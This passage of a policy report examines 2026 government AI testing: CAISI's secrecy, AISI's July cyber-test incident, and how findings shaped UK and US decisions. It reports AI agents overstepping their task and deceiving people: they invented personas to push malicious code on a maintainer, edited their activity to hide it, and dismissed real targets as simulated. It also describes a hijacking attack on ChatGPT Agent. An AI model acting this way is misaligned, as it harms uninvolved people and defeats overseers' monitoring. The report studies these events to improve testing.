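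The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices in September to obtain the rules. Its *Complaint* (2026) relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

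Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. If a government asks companies for more of this information because it promises confidentiality, it also has more information to protect.

### What CAISI has published

The table lists the assessments of named models that CAISI appears to have published, including two from when it was the US AI Safety Institute. Reports that only use a model for comparison do not count as assessments of that model.

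| Date | Model assessed | Country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), with AISI | United States |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1, with AISI | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| Tested November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with AISI | China |

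Five of the seven published reports cover Chinese developers' models and two cover American ones, with none on an American model since 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when five of the seven reports had been published. One report can draw on several evaluations, so the share of evaluations CAISI has published is unclear, but it has clearly kept most of its work on American models private.

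The imbalance has an innocent explanation. CAISI can download an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but it tests unreleased American models under agreements that, in their earlier form, did not provide for public transparency. Reports on Chinese models are also useful to American readers, because the House Homeland Security Committee found that companies across the economy already use those models. But the result suits the administration, since readers learn a good deal about Chinese weaknesses and learn about American ones mainly from the comparison columns. CAISI concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a similar verdict on V4.

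Those columns make the GLM-5.2 report one of the few public sources of CAISI's own scores for recent American models. On a test of exploit writing, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% of the available points, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Two weeks later, the text of the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave scores for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them.

In June 2026, between the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings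 help researchers and companies that build tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also supported the NSA's role, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

CAISI then published both July reports, so any pause either had exceptions for Chinese models or had not fully taken effect. It updated the Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. Two former officials said staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought closer ties might bring it more prominence and money.

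Publication would make such interference harder, because changing a public score leaves evidence that outsiders can question. A lack of money may partly explain the silence, though. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has had no permanent director since the last one resigned. Careful reports take staff time, but a lack of money would explain a slowdown better than a complete stop.

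### Errors that outsiders can catch

Publishing test reports lets outsiders check them for inconsistencies. CAISI's report dated 8 July gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the exploit-writing test, with a stated margin of 0.9 points, but the Kimi K3 assessment gives a UK AISI / CAISI figure of 24% for the same model and test. The testers may have run the test again or changed the settings. The difference does not affect the main conclusion, because Kimi K3 scored 32%, but a reader tracking progress over time needs to know which figure to use. The report dated 8 July also gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so someone must have edited it after its stated date.

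Readers can use published scores and margins of error to check conclusions, as well as to catch typing errors. On CAISI's private coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 ± 4.0. If those margins are standard errors, as they are in the report's charts, the standard error of the difference is √(4.5² + 4.0²), or about 6 points. The 19-point gap is more than three times that, which is good evidence that Opus is better at this kind of work. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8 ± 5.4, too close to GLM-5.2 to rank the two. Readers could not tell these cases apart if a government announced only a ranking, or only that one model was "significantly" better.

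No outsider can check the classified benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no independent expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

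This would catch some errors with little risk to secrecy, although it would lengthen a review meant to last no more than 30 days. It would not fully replace publication, because the centres depend on the defence department for much of their work and may hesitate to embarrass it, and a handful of cleared specialists will miss mistakes that thousands of readers would notice. The arrangement suits tasks that have to stay secret, but it does not justify withholding everything else.

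### A classified list turned into a filter

People can benefit from secret knowledge without seeing it. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US energy department responsible for nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. Anthropic's staff could not see much of what the agency knew, so the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share. The list was meant to separate questions about building weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations, and tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts.

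Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier was already running on conversations with Claude and had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests. It had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2% of those gave an overall error rate of about 4% (0.052 × 0.77 ≈ 0.04). Harmful content is far rarer in real conversations. If ten in every million conversations were harmful, a filter that wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 10,000 false alarms for nine or ten real catches. Even a test with 300 harmless prompts and no false alarms could not rule out a 1% rate, because a filter with that rate would flag none of the 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic did find false alarms in real use, when news from the Middle East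 led people to discuss nuclear weapons.

The filter is still the best argument for classified cooperation. The public got a better safeguard than Anthropic could have designed alone, and the NNSA did not have to reveal any weapon designs. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders cannot find out whether the list has gaps, because they would need the knowledge that the list is meant to protect.

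This method suits hacking less well than nuclear weapons. Governments hold much of the world's expertise in nuclear weapons, and the basic physics does not change, whereas many of the best hackers work for private companies and new software flaws appear daily. A secret list of warning signs for cyberattacks would quickly go out of date and leave out much of what private specialists know. The NNSA case is therefore a stronger argument for secrecy about biological and nuclear tests than about the cyber benchmark, the part the June order classified.

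### AISI's compromise

AISI publishes summaries and withholds the most dangerous details. For Zero Energy, it disclosed enough about the set-up for outsiders to calculate error bars and to see that the result is little evidence about breaking in from outside. A security chief could use the summary to argue for overnight monitoring without knowing the exact attack. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report follows much the same pattern, so the two institutes differ more in which models they report on and whether they still publish than in how they write reports.

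AISI's practice also has a drawback. The institute decides what to leave out, and outsiders cannot check whether it withholds something because publishing it would be dangerous or because it would annoy a developer. AISI could reduce this doubt by giving a reason for each omission, such as "contains an unpatched flaw", and a date for reviewing the decision.

Supporters of secrecy also expect companies to share more information if it is kept confidential. That is plausible for source code, training methods and unreleased products. But there is little evidence that publishing unflattering scores drives companies away, and OpenAI kept working with AISI after the critical report on GPT-6 Astra. By August OpenAI had also asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that does well in tests may want an independent body to publish the results, because customers will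 trust them more than results the company publishes itself.

Publishing test results also benefits voters, though this benefit is harder to measure. The Associated Press story compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which American officials crash cars into walls and publish the results. The comparison is imperfect because AI test results, unlike crash reports, could help someone cause harm. But when officials test AI products and publish nothing, buyers cannot choose the safer product, and voters cannot ask why the government allowed a bad one.

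### Evidence that secrecy costs more than it saves

Most of the argument rests on guesses about how people would react to information, and governments could replace several of these guesses with evidence.

AISI could measure how much secrecy protects its tasks by retiring 100 of them, publishing 50 chosen at random and keeping the other 50 private. If models released a year later improved equally on both halves, leaks would matter less than testers fear. If scores rose much faster on the published half, the gap would show how much publication inflates them.

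Governments should also test whether defenders use detailed results. A government could send a full summary of a new model's abilities to 200 randomly chosen hospitals and its usual advice to 200 others. If 50% of hospitals normally install urgent patches within a month and the summary raised that to 65%, the trial would have about an 86% chance of detecting the difference. If both groups installed patches at the same rate, the case for publishing would depend on whether detailed results help researchers and voters.

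Incident teams could test the claim about attackers by recording whether criminals' tools copy scaffolds, prompts or exploits from government reports. In November the NCSC found attackers using known weaknesses and easily available tools, which gives no sign so far that they needed such help. The institutes could test the claim about companies from their own records, by comparing how many days of access each developer gave, and to which version of its model, before and after a critical report. A steady fall in access after such reports would strengthen the case for confidentiality.

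For the classified benchmark, cleared assessors could rerun a sample of the NSA's decisions and publish only the number they disagreed with. No disagreements in 20 cases would suggest that the true disagreement rate was below about 14% (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Five or six would suggest that secrecy was hiding serious mistakes, and that some developers had waited for unnecessary reviews or skipped necessary ones.

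The agencies could also declassify each score once open-weight models reach the same ability. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on hacking after four to seven months, and by then anyone can measure that ability on a downloaded model. Outsiders could use the released scores to check whether the old thresholds had been sensible and to ask defenders what they would have done with an earlier warning. Secrecy would have done more harm than good if hospitals and banks could name attacks they would have stopped with that warning, and the agencies could not name any that secrecy had prevented.

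## The risks of running dangerous tests

In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. No harm seems to have followed, and AISI learned something important about how models behave. But AISI had given the agents open internet access, which was probably not necessary to measure their hacking ability.

### Three days in July

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a test that began as a routine comparison of two cyber ranges. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left the agents connected to the internet, because a human attacker would have internet access and wouldn't be restricted by filters.

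In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files, some of them malicious, directly to people. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

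The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. It worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted.

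AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The agents had begun on 25 July. AISI had general security monitoring but no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so agents that sent no unusual traffic might have continued for longer. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

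| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If all the runs were independent, chance would produce a split between Mythos 5 and Sol at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. But some agents built on what earlier ones had left, so the runs were not all independent, and the evidence against Mythos 5 is weaker than the count suggests.

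AISI's own mistakes contributed to the agents' attacks on outsiders. In a number of runs, faulty instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope. This only partly explains the attacks, because agents in some other runs also left that scope despite having everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. When AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, clearer limits almost eliminated such attacks, so a few more sentences of instruction might have prevented many of the earlier ones.

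AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". It had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It cautioned that it had seen few events, under unusual conditions, and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. The agents had used the connection AISI gave them rather than breaking out of their sandbox, a danger for which AISI had published a benchmark in March.

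AISI lists similar incidents during tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. There may be others nobody has found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident that Anthropic didn't discover until August. AISI has been auditing its own past tests in case they include undiscovered incidents.

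### What the pause cost

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and worked on its security with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control of agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them.

The riskiest tests stopped for about nine weeks, counting from 28 July. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 37% in that time. A nine-week pause would matter little if progress were smooth, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the middle of this one. AISI's results for Astra on the Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved, came out only in December. If AISI had run that test before Astra's release on 3 September, defenders could have had up to three months'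 more warning. The range may not have been ready by then, so the pause explains at most part of the delay.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House's request to hold models back from AISI covered these releases. AISI would therefore probably have missed the chance to test them early even if its laboratory had been working normally.

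Accidents at companies also reduced what outsiders could learn. After Claude models breached live systems during tests, Anthropic stopped outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for about a month and resumed it by 1 September with stricter safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). A government could therefore have lost access for about a month even if its own tests had caused no accidents.

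Officials still had some evidence despite the pause. AISI tested Astra's behaviour in a simulation before its release, and Irregular tested its hacking ability. But governments mostly lacked their own measurement of how far the newest models could get in a full attack.

### What AISI learned by accident

AISI set out to measure whether models could solve a hacking challenge. It had not planned to test whether they would deceive strangers to do it, and testers can only plan tests for behaviour they have thought of. Once AISI had seen this behaviour, it could look for it in other models. Little more than a month after the alert, OpenAI published AISI's finding that Astra also attacked outsiders in simulations.

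AISI also wanted to know why Mythos 5 had done it. AISI (2026) argues that the question matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks. If the agent believed that everyone it contacted was fictional, the incident would be weaker evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this by rebuilding the test as a simulation. As in July, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

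The second finding is more worrying. A model that sincerely mistook people for fictions should give the same answer when asked directly about harm. The answers suggest instead that the reasoning about simulation is partly an excuse. A more innocent possibility is that the question prompts the model to consider something it had overlooked. Either way, an operator can't rely on the model to notice that its targets are real. Invalid justifications also make monitoring harder, because a monitor reading the model's reasoning will find what looks like an honest mistake.

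The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. This is sensible, at least for models like Mythos 5, because in July the model mistook real people for part of a simulation. But a model may attack more or less often in simulations than in reality, so the rates from simulated tests remain uncertain.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's inquiry. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they more often recognise a test. This is the most important open question about the incident, because only better training would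 make the models safer in ordinary use. Neither organisation is neutral, since AISI was examining its own accident and Anthropic its own product. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

### What tests lose offline

AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. The Astra models solved Zero Energy without a connection, and an offline success is at least as convincing as an online one. An offline failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have failed only for lack of a program that any criminal could get. Nobody knows whether Sol would have done better on that range with a connection.

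Testers can keep much of the benefit of internet access by letting agents download from approved sites but not post or send anything. The worst actions in July all involved contacting or publishing to the outside world, so this restriction would probably have prevented them. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. It admitted that it had once judged the risk of open access in cyber tests acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

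Behaviour towards people is much harder to study offline. AISI's simulated test of Astra was safe and produced far more data than the July incident. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in one of every 1,000 long tasks. In 122 test runs, there would be only about an 11% chance of seeing an attack, compared with 95% in 3,000 simulated runs. If customers gave the model 100,000 such tasks a day, it would attack outsiders about 100 times a day, so it is well worth discovering this behaviour before release.

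However, a simulation cannot show whether an attack would have worked. The maintainer in July was a person who became suspicious, but a simulated maintainer accepts or rejects code based on another model's prediction of what a maintainer would do. Testers could recruit 50 programmers to review code for a month and warn them that some of it may come from a hostile agent. The warning would make them more careful than usual, so the study would probably underestimate how often the deception works.

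Simulations also contain mistakes, and Astra sometimes noticed them. More realistic surroundings would provide better evidence, but there is a limit to how realistic testers should make them. The people the agents targeted in July had not agreed to take part in an experiment and gained nothing from it. Better knowledge of models might protect many others, but that doesn't justify repeating the risk when a restricted connection or a simulation would answer most of the same questions.

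### Guarding models without safeguards

Government testers often get access to unreleased models with their filters turned off. A criminal who stole a tester's password could therefore do more damage than one who stole an ordinary customer's.

Attackers have already targeted at least one organisation that tests frontier models. METR (2026) reports that somebody stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treats both as near misses. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and the theft would have been far more serious if it had opened an unreleased model without filters. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that unauthorised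 users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor in April.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the test has ended. The paper draws on discussions with 39 experts and had Google's support. It covers private testers, not governments, but AISI faces the same dilemma. Developers limit access because they fear a leak, and testers then cannot do the job properly. The paper recommends, among other principles, limiting access to what a test needs and ending it on a set date. Under such a rule, a chemistry team might get a model with its chemistry filters off and its hacking filters on.

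The most useful kinds of access are also the hardest to protect. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need to examine models' internal workings, because models increasingly recognise tests and may not mention this in their written reasoning. If this access led to the theft of a model's parameters, the developer could never recover them, whereas it can cancel a stolen access key in minutes. Testers could avoid moving the parameters by working on the developer's own computers, but the developer might then see the private test questions. That would be a serious problem for classified tests of biological or nuclear knowledge.

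The evidence gives no reason to think that a laboratory is safer because of the country it is in, which matters to the dispute over who should get new models first. The White House wanted American systems secured before allies received them, and anyone who shares that view could cite AISI's incident as a further reason for caution. But American developers had similar accidents, and METR and Anthropic are both American.

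A better argument for restricting access is that every extra holder makes a leak more likely, but one more holder adds little to the risk when many already have the model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, for independent testers and for the companies and researchers who defend networks. The defenders are likely to be by far the largest group. Suppose a developer shares an unreleased model with 50 trusted partners, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 39.5%. Adding AISI as a 51st partner with the same 1% risk raises it to about 40.1%. That increase is small compared with the value of an independent test, provided that AISI is as secure as the other partners.

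An American task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If government laboratories and private testers had the same duty, governments could use a common record of incidents to compare how often each had lost control of a model and how quickly it had noticed. AISI took three days to notice the July incident and another week to disclose it, but few other laboratories have published enough to show whether that is slow.

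## How findings reach decisions

Developers have fixed flaws within a day of state testers reporting them, and British ministers have issued a warning within days of a test result. Test results have had much less visible effect on decisions that cost a lot of money or restrict a company. No publicly documented test by AISI or CAISI has stopped a model's release, and after the biggest results of 2026, officials mostly repeated advice they had given before.

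### Reports to developers

The quickest results come from private reports. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other software on a customer's behalf. The testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the model, in an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

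OpenAI didn't know about the flaws, so it couldn't have fixed them without being told, although a private tester might have found them too. It also had good reason to fix them, since they endangered its customers and were quick to repair. Fixes that need new technology take longer. Anthropic, for example, announced its nuclear filter 16 months after the NNSA began assessing its models.

In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, the science ministry credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but this count does not show how many of them developers fixed. Without naming any products, the ministry could also publish how many flaws developers fixed before release, the median time to a fix, and how many attacks still worked when AISI tried them again.

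AISI's reports may have helped make models harder to jailbreak. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because developers also run their own red teams.

### Eight days in April

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its own evaluation the following week. On 15 April, the science secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to business leaders, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

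| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the system card |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the Mythos Preview system card | – |
| By 15 April | AISI publishes its evaluation of the model | Up to 8 days |
| 15 April | Two ministers write to business leaders | 8 days |
| 30 April | AISI publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.5 | 23 days |
| 5 May | CAISI announces agreements with three more developers | 28 days |
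| 4 June | An industry witness cites AISI's GPT-5.5 test to a House subcommittee | 58 days |
| June | The Five Eyes agencies issue a warning; President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 8 to 12 weeks |

In *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) relied heavily on AISI, which they wrote had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". They asked every company to discuss cyber risk at its next board meeting if the board had not done so recently. They also asked companies to get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as updated software and strong passwords, and to join Early Warning, a free NCSC service that tells organisations about possible attacks on them.

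The ministers acknowledged that these were the usual measures against ordinary attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had given much the same advice in its evaluation, which recommended security updates, access controls and thorough logging. AISI and the NCSC had also published joint advice on using AI for defence on 30 March, before the Mythos announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The letter's main contribution was to send familiar advice to company boards under two ministers' names, so that chief executives who never read technical blogs might read it.

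Ministers would probably have issued some kind of warning on Anthropic's word alone, roughly as New Zealand's cyber agency did. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* relied on what Anthropic had said about Mythos and warned that attackers could use such models to exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale. But a company that announces a dangerously capable model is also advertising it, so officials have good reason to want a second opinion. AISI could also compare Mythos with rival companies' models on the same tasks and estimate how fast the whole field was advancing.

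The letter left out some of that estimate's detail. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that AISI thought "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, and it described the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, not their capabilities in general. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means about sixfold. The ministers may have had a newer figure that took Mythos into account.

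Part of the change from eight months may have come from leaving slower years out of the calculation, but the comparison also makes it sound as if progress had suddenly doubled in speed. Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, read it that way and told Computing that the pace was twice what it had been a few months earlier. The letter also did not mention that AISI's ranges had no active defenders. These omissions did little harm in April, because companies should install updates and keep backups at either rate of progress. They would matter more if ministers used the same figures to decide when a hospital must replace its computers.

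It is unclear whether the letter changed what companies did. The government could find out cheaply by comparing weekly applications for Cyber Essentials and sign-ups to Early Warning before and after 15 April. A rise lasting a fortnight would suggest boards had noticed the letter, and if it lasted six months, that would suggest they had changed their habits.

### The June warning and the American order

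The next pieces of advice went further than the letter. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, published around May, told organisations to get ready for a large number of patches. The agency expected these to fix decades of technical debt, meaning old weaknesses and shortcuts that nobody had gone back to repair. The advice was useful because it warned IT departments of a specific problem they were about to have. Software makers did then issue patches at record rates.

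In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies published a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, which urged organisations to act swiftly. The Decoder connects the NCSC's international warnings with the large gains that AISI had measured in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI's results probably helped the British side make its case, but the Americans had their own testers and their own contacts with Anthropic. The statement came between seven and eleven weeks after AISI's evaluation. The delay may be because five governments had to agree on the text, but it is long for a warning that gave the timescale of the danger as months.

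The biggest policy change of the spring was Executive Order 14409, which gave American security agencies a much larger role in testing. It directed agencies to build a benchmark, which shows that the White House didn't want to depend on developers' own results. The public evidence doesn't show that AISI's evaluation influenced the order. The order came about two months after Mythos, but CAISI had already been testing American models for more than a year, and the new agreements in May show that officials were expanding that work anyway.

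Anthropic's own decision to restrict who could use Mythos probably did the most to limit the immediate danger from the model. AISI had no power to order this. If Anthropic had put Mythos on general sale, ministers could have sent the same letter, but attackers would have had the model before company boards had met.

### What Congress heard

On 4 June Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, gave evidence to the House subcommittee responsible for cybersecurity. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) cites AISI's GPT-5.5 test and Anthropic's own results for Mythos as evidence that models can now carry out complex cyber tasks by themselves.

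Meserole told the subcommittee that GPT-5.5 had "solved" a complex AISI range. AISI had reported that the model did so in two of ten attempts, with no defenders present. A member of Congress could easily have taken "solved" to mean that the model usually succeeds.

The testimony also presented the new models as unsurprising. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of that year scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above the forecast. But scores on this test cannot rise much further, and the increase from 80% to 93% cut the share of failed tasks by about two thirds, from 20% to 7%. AISI's cyber time horizons have no such ceiling, although AISI was running out of long tasks. They showed both Mythos and GPT-5.5 well above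 the earlier trends, so AISI's own analysis would have given the subcommittee a different impression.

Meserole was probably right that policymakers knew little about how fast these abilities were growing. AISI had been publishing results for about two years by then, so publication alone had not solved the problem. He proposed strengthening existing channels between companies and government, and sending fewer but more important findings through them. He did not ask for any particular law, and his organisation has a policy against lobbying.

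Ministers also pass government findings to legislators. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that, in a parliamentary answer on 8 July, the British government relayed the NCSC's view that attackers were highly likely to use AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology by 2028. The answer did not tell members of Parliament how much of that view came from testing models.

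### The first of December

The second case began in early August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. By early September, Irregular had reported that Astra's average success rate on simulated attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone responsible for a company's security could therefore have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting much better at hacking three months before AISI published its results.

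AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy on 13 November. OpenAI released the model about five days later and itself rated it Critical, as Constantin notes. AISI published on 1 December, 18 days after its last run. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh. It could respond quickly because it had advised on the range's design and evidently knew the results in advance.

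KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the fullest account of the NCSC's advice. The agency told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that they should review any risk they had accepted as manageable. It wanted technical teams to take as many systems as possible off the public internet and patch the rest within hours instead of days. It also told them to replace or disconnect old systems that nobody could scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an attacker might already be inside them.

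The agency warned against reading the test results as proof "that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and added that such attacks would probably be detectable. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* notes that none of the advice was new and that the NCSC only wanted organisations to follow it faster.

The NCSC's advice fits the test less closely than it seems to. Its first priority was internet-facing systems, but the misconfigured router on Zero Energy let the models skip that part of the attack. The NCSC's record of real incidents supports this priority better. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations started when attackers exploited a public-facing application, exploited a remote service, misused a valid account or sent a phishing message. Zero Energy supports the advice indirectly. If a model that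 gets a foothold can usually take over the rest of an unwatched network, a company gains more from keeping the model out.

The influence of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) research is clearest in the NCSC's planning date. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expected open-weight models to reach hacking ability comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, because AISI's work suggested that they trail the frontier by four to six months. AISI had warned that such lags describe only past models, but the NCSC's forecast is cautious. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so the forecast would be right for any lag between about four and 16 months. The longest lag that AISI measured in 2025 was ten months, which would put the date in July 2027.

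A company planning to replace its old systems over two years now has a reason to start with the ones that face the internet. It could have had this reason in September if the NCSC had trusted OpenAI and Irregular. The agency issued other warnings that autumn, but it told organisations to redo their risk analyses only after AISI's result, 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. AISI's test therefore seems to have made more difference in December than in April. On 24 November, however, the NCSC had also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which alone might have led to similar advice.

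### Intelligence forecasts

The NCSC also publishes formal forecasts, and these reach ministers as intelligence assessments. The public versions go back to January 2024, when the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It assumed no significant breakthrough in AI during that time.

The next forecast came in May 2025 and looked ahead to 2027. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible, launched it at the NCSC's annual conference. Tech Monitor quotes him as saying that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", so officials had already seen at least some of its content in secret. The NCSC expected AI to make parts of an attack more effective and efficient, and to create a "digital divide" between systems that kept up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not. The NCSC added in its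 press release that AI tools would help attackers exploit known flaws.

Martin reports that, in its forecast to 2028, the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. The NCSC also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals.

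| Forecast | Looks ahead to | Main expectation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Early 2026 | More attacks with greater impact |
| May 2025 | 2027 | More frequent and intense attacks, and a divide between protected and vulnerable systems |
| Autumn 2026 | 2028 | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure; routine use of AI by hostile states |

These forecasts concern different events, so the table does not show that the NCSC's estimate of any one danger has risen. The newest forecast is easier to check because an attack of this kind will either happen or not, but the agency would first have to clarify two terms. "By 2028" could mean by the beginning or the end of that year, and "AI-powered malware" could mean several things. Meserole mentions malware from autumn 2025 that used a general AI model to write malicious functions as it ran, so that technique is already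 more than a year old.

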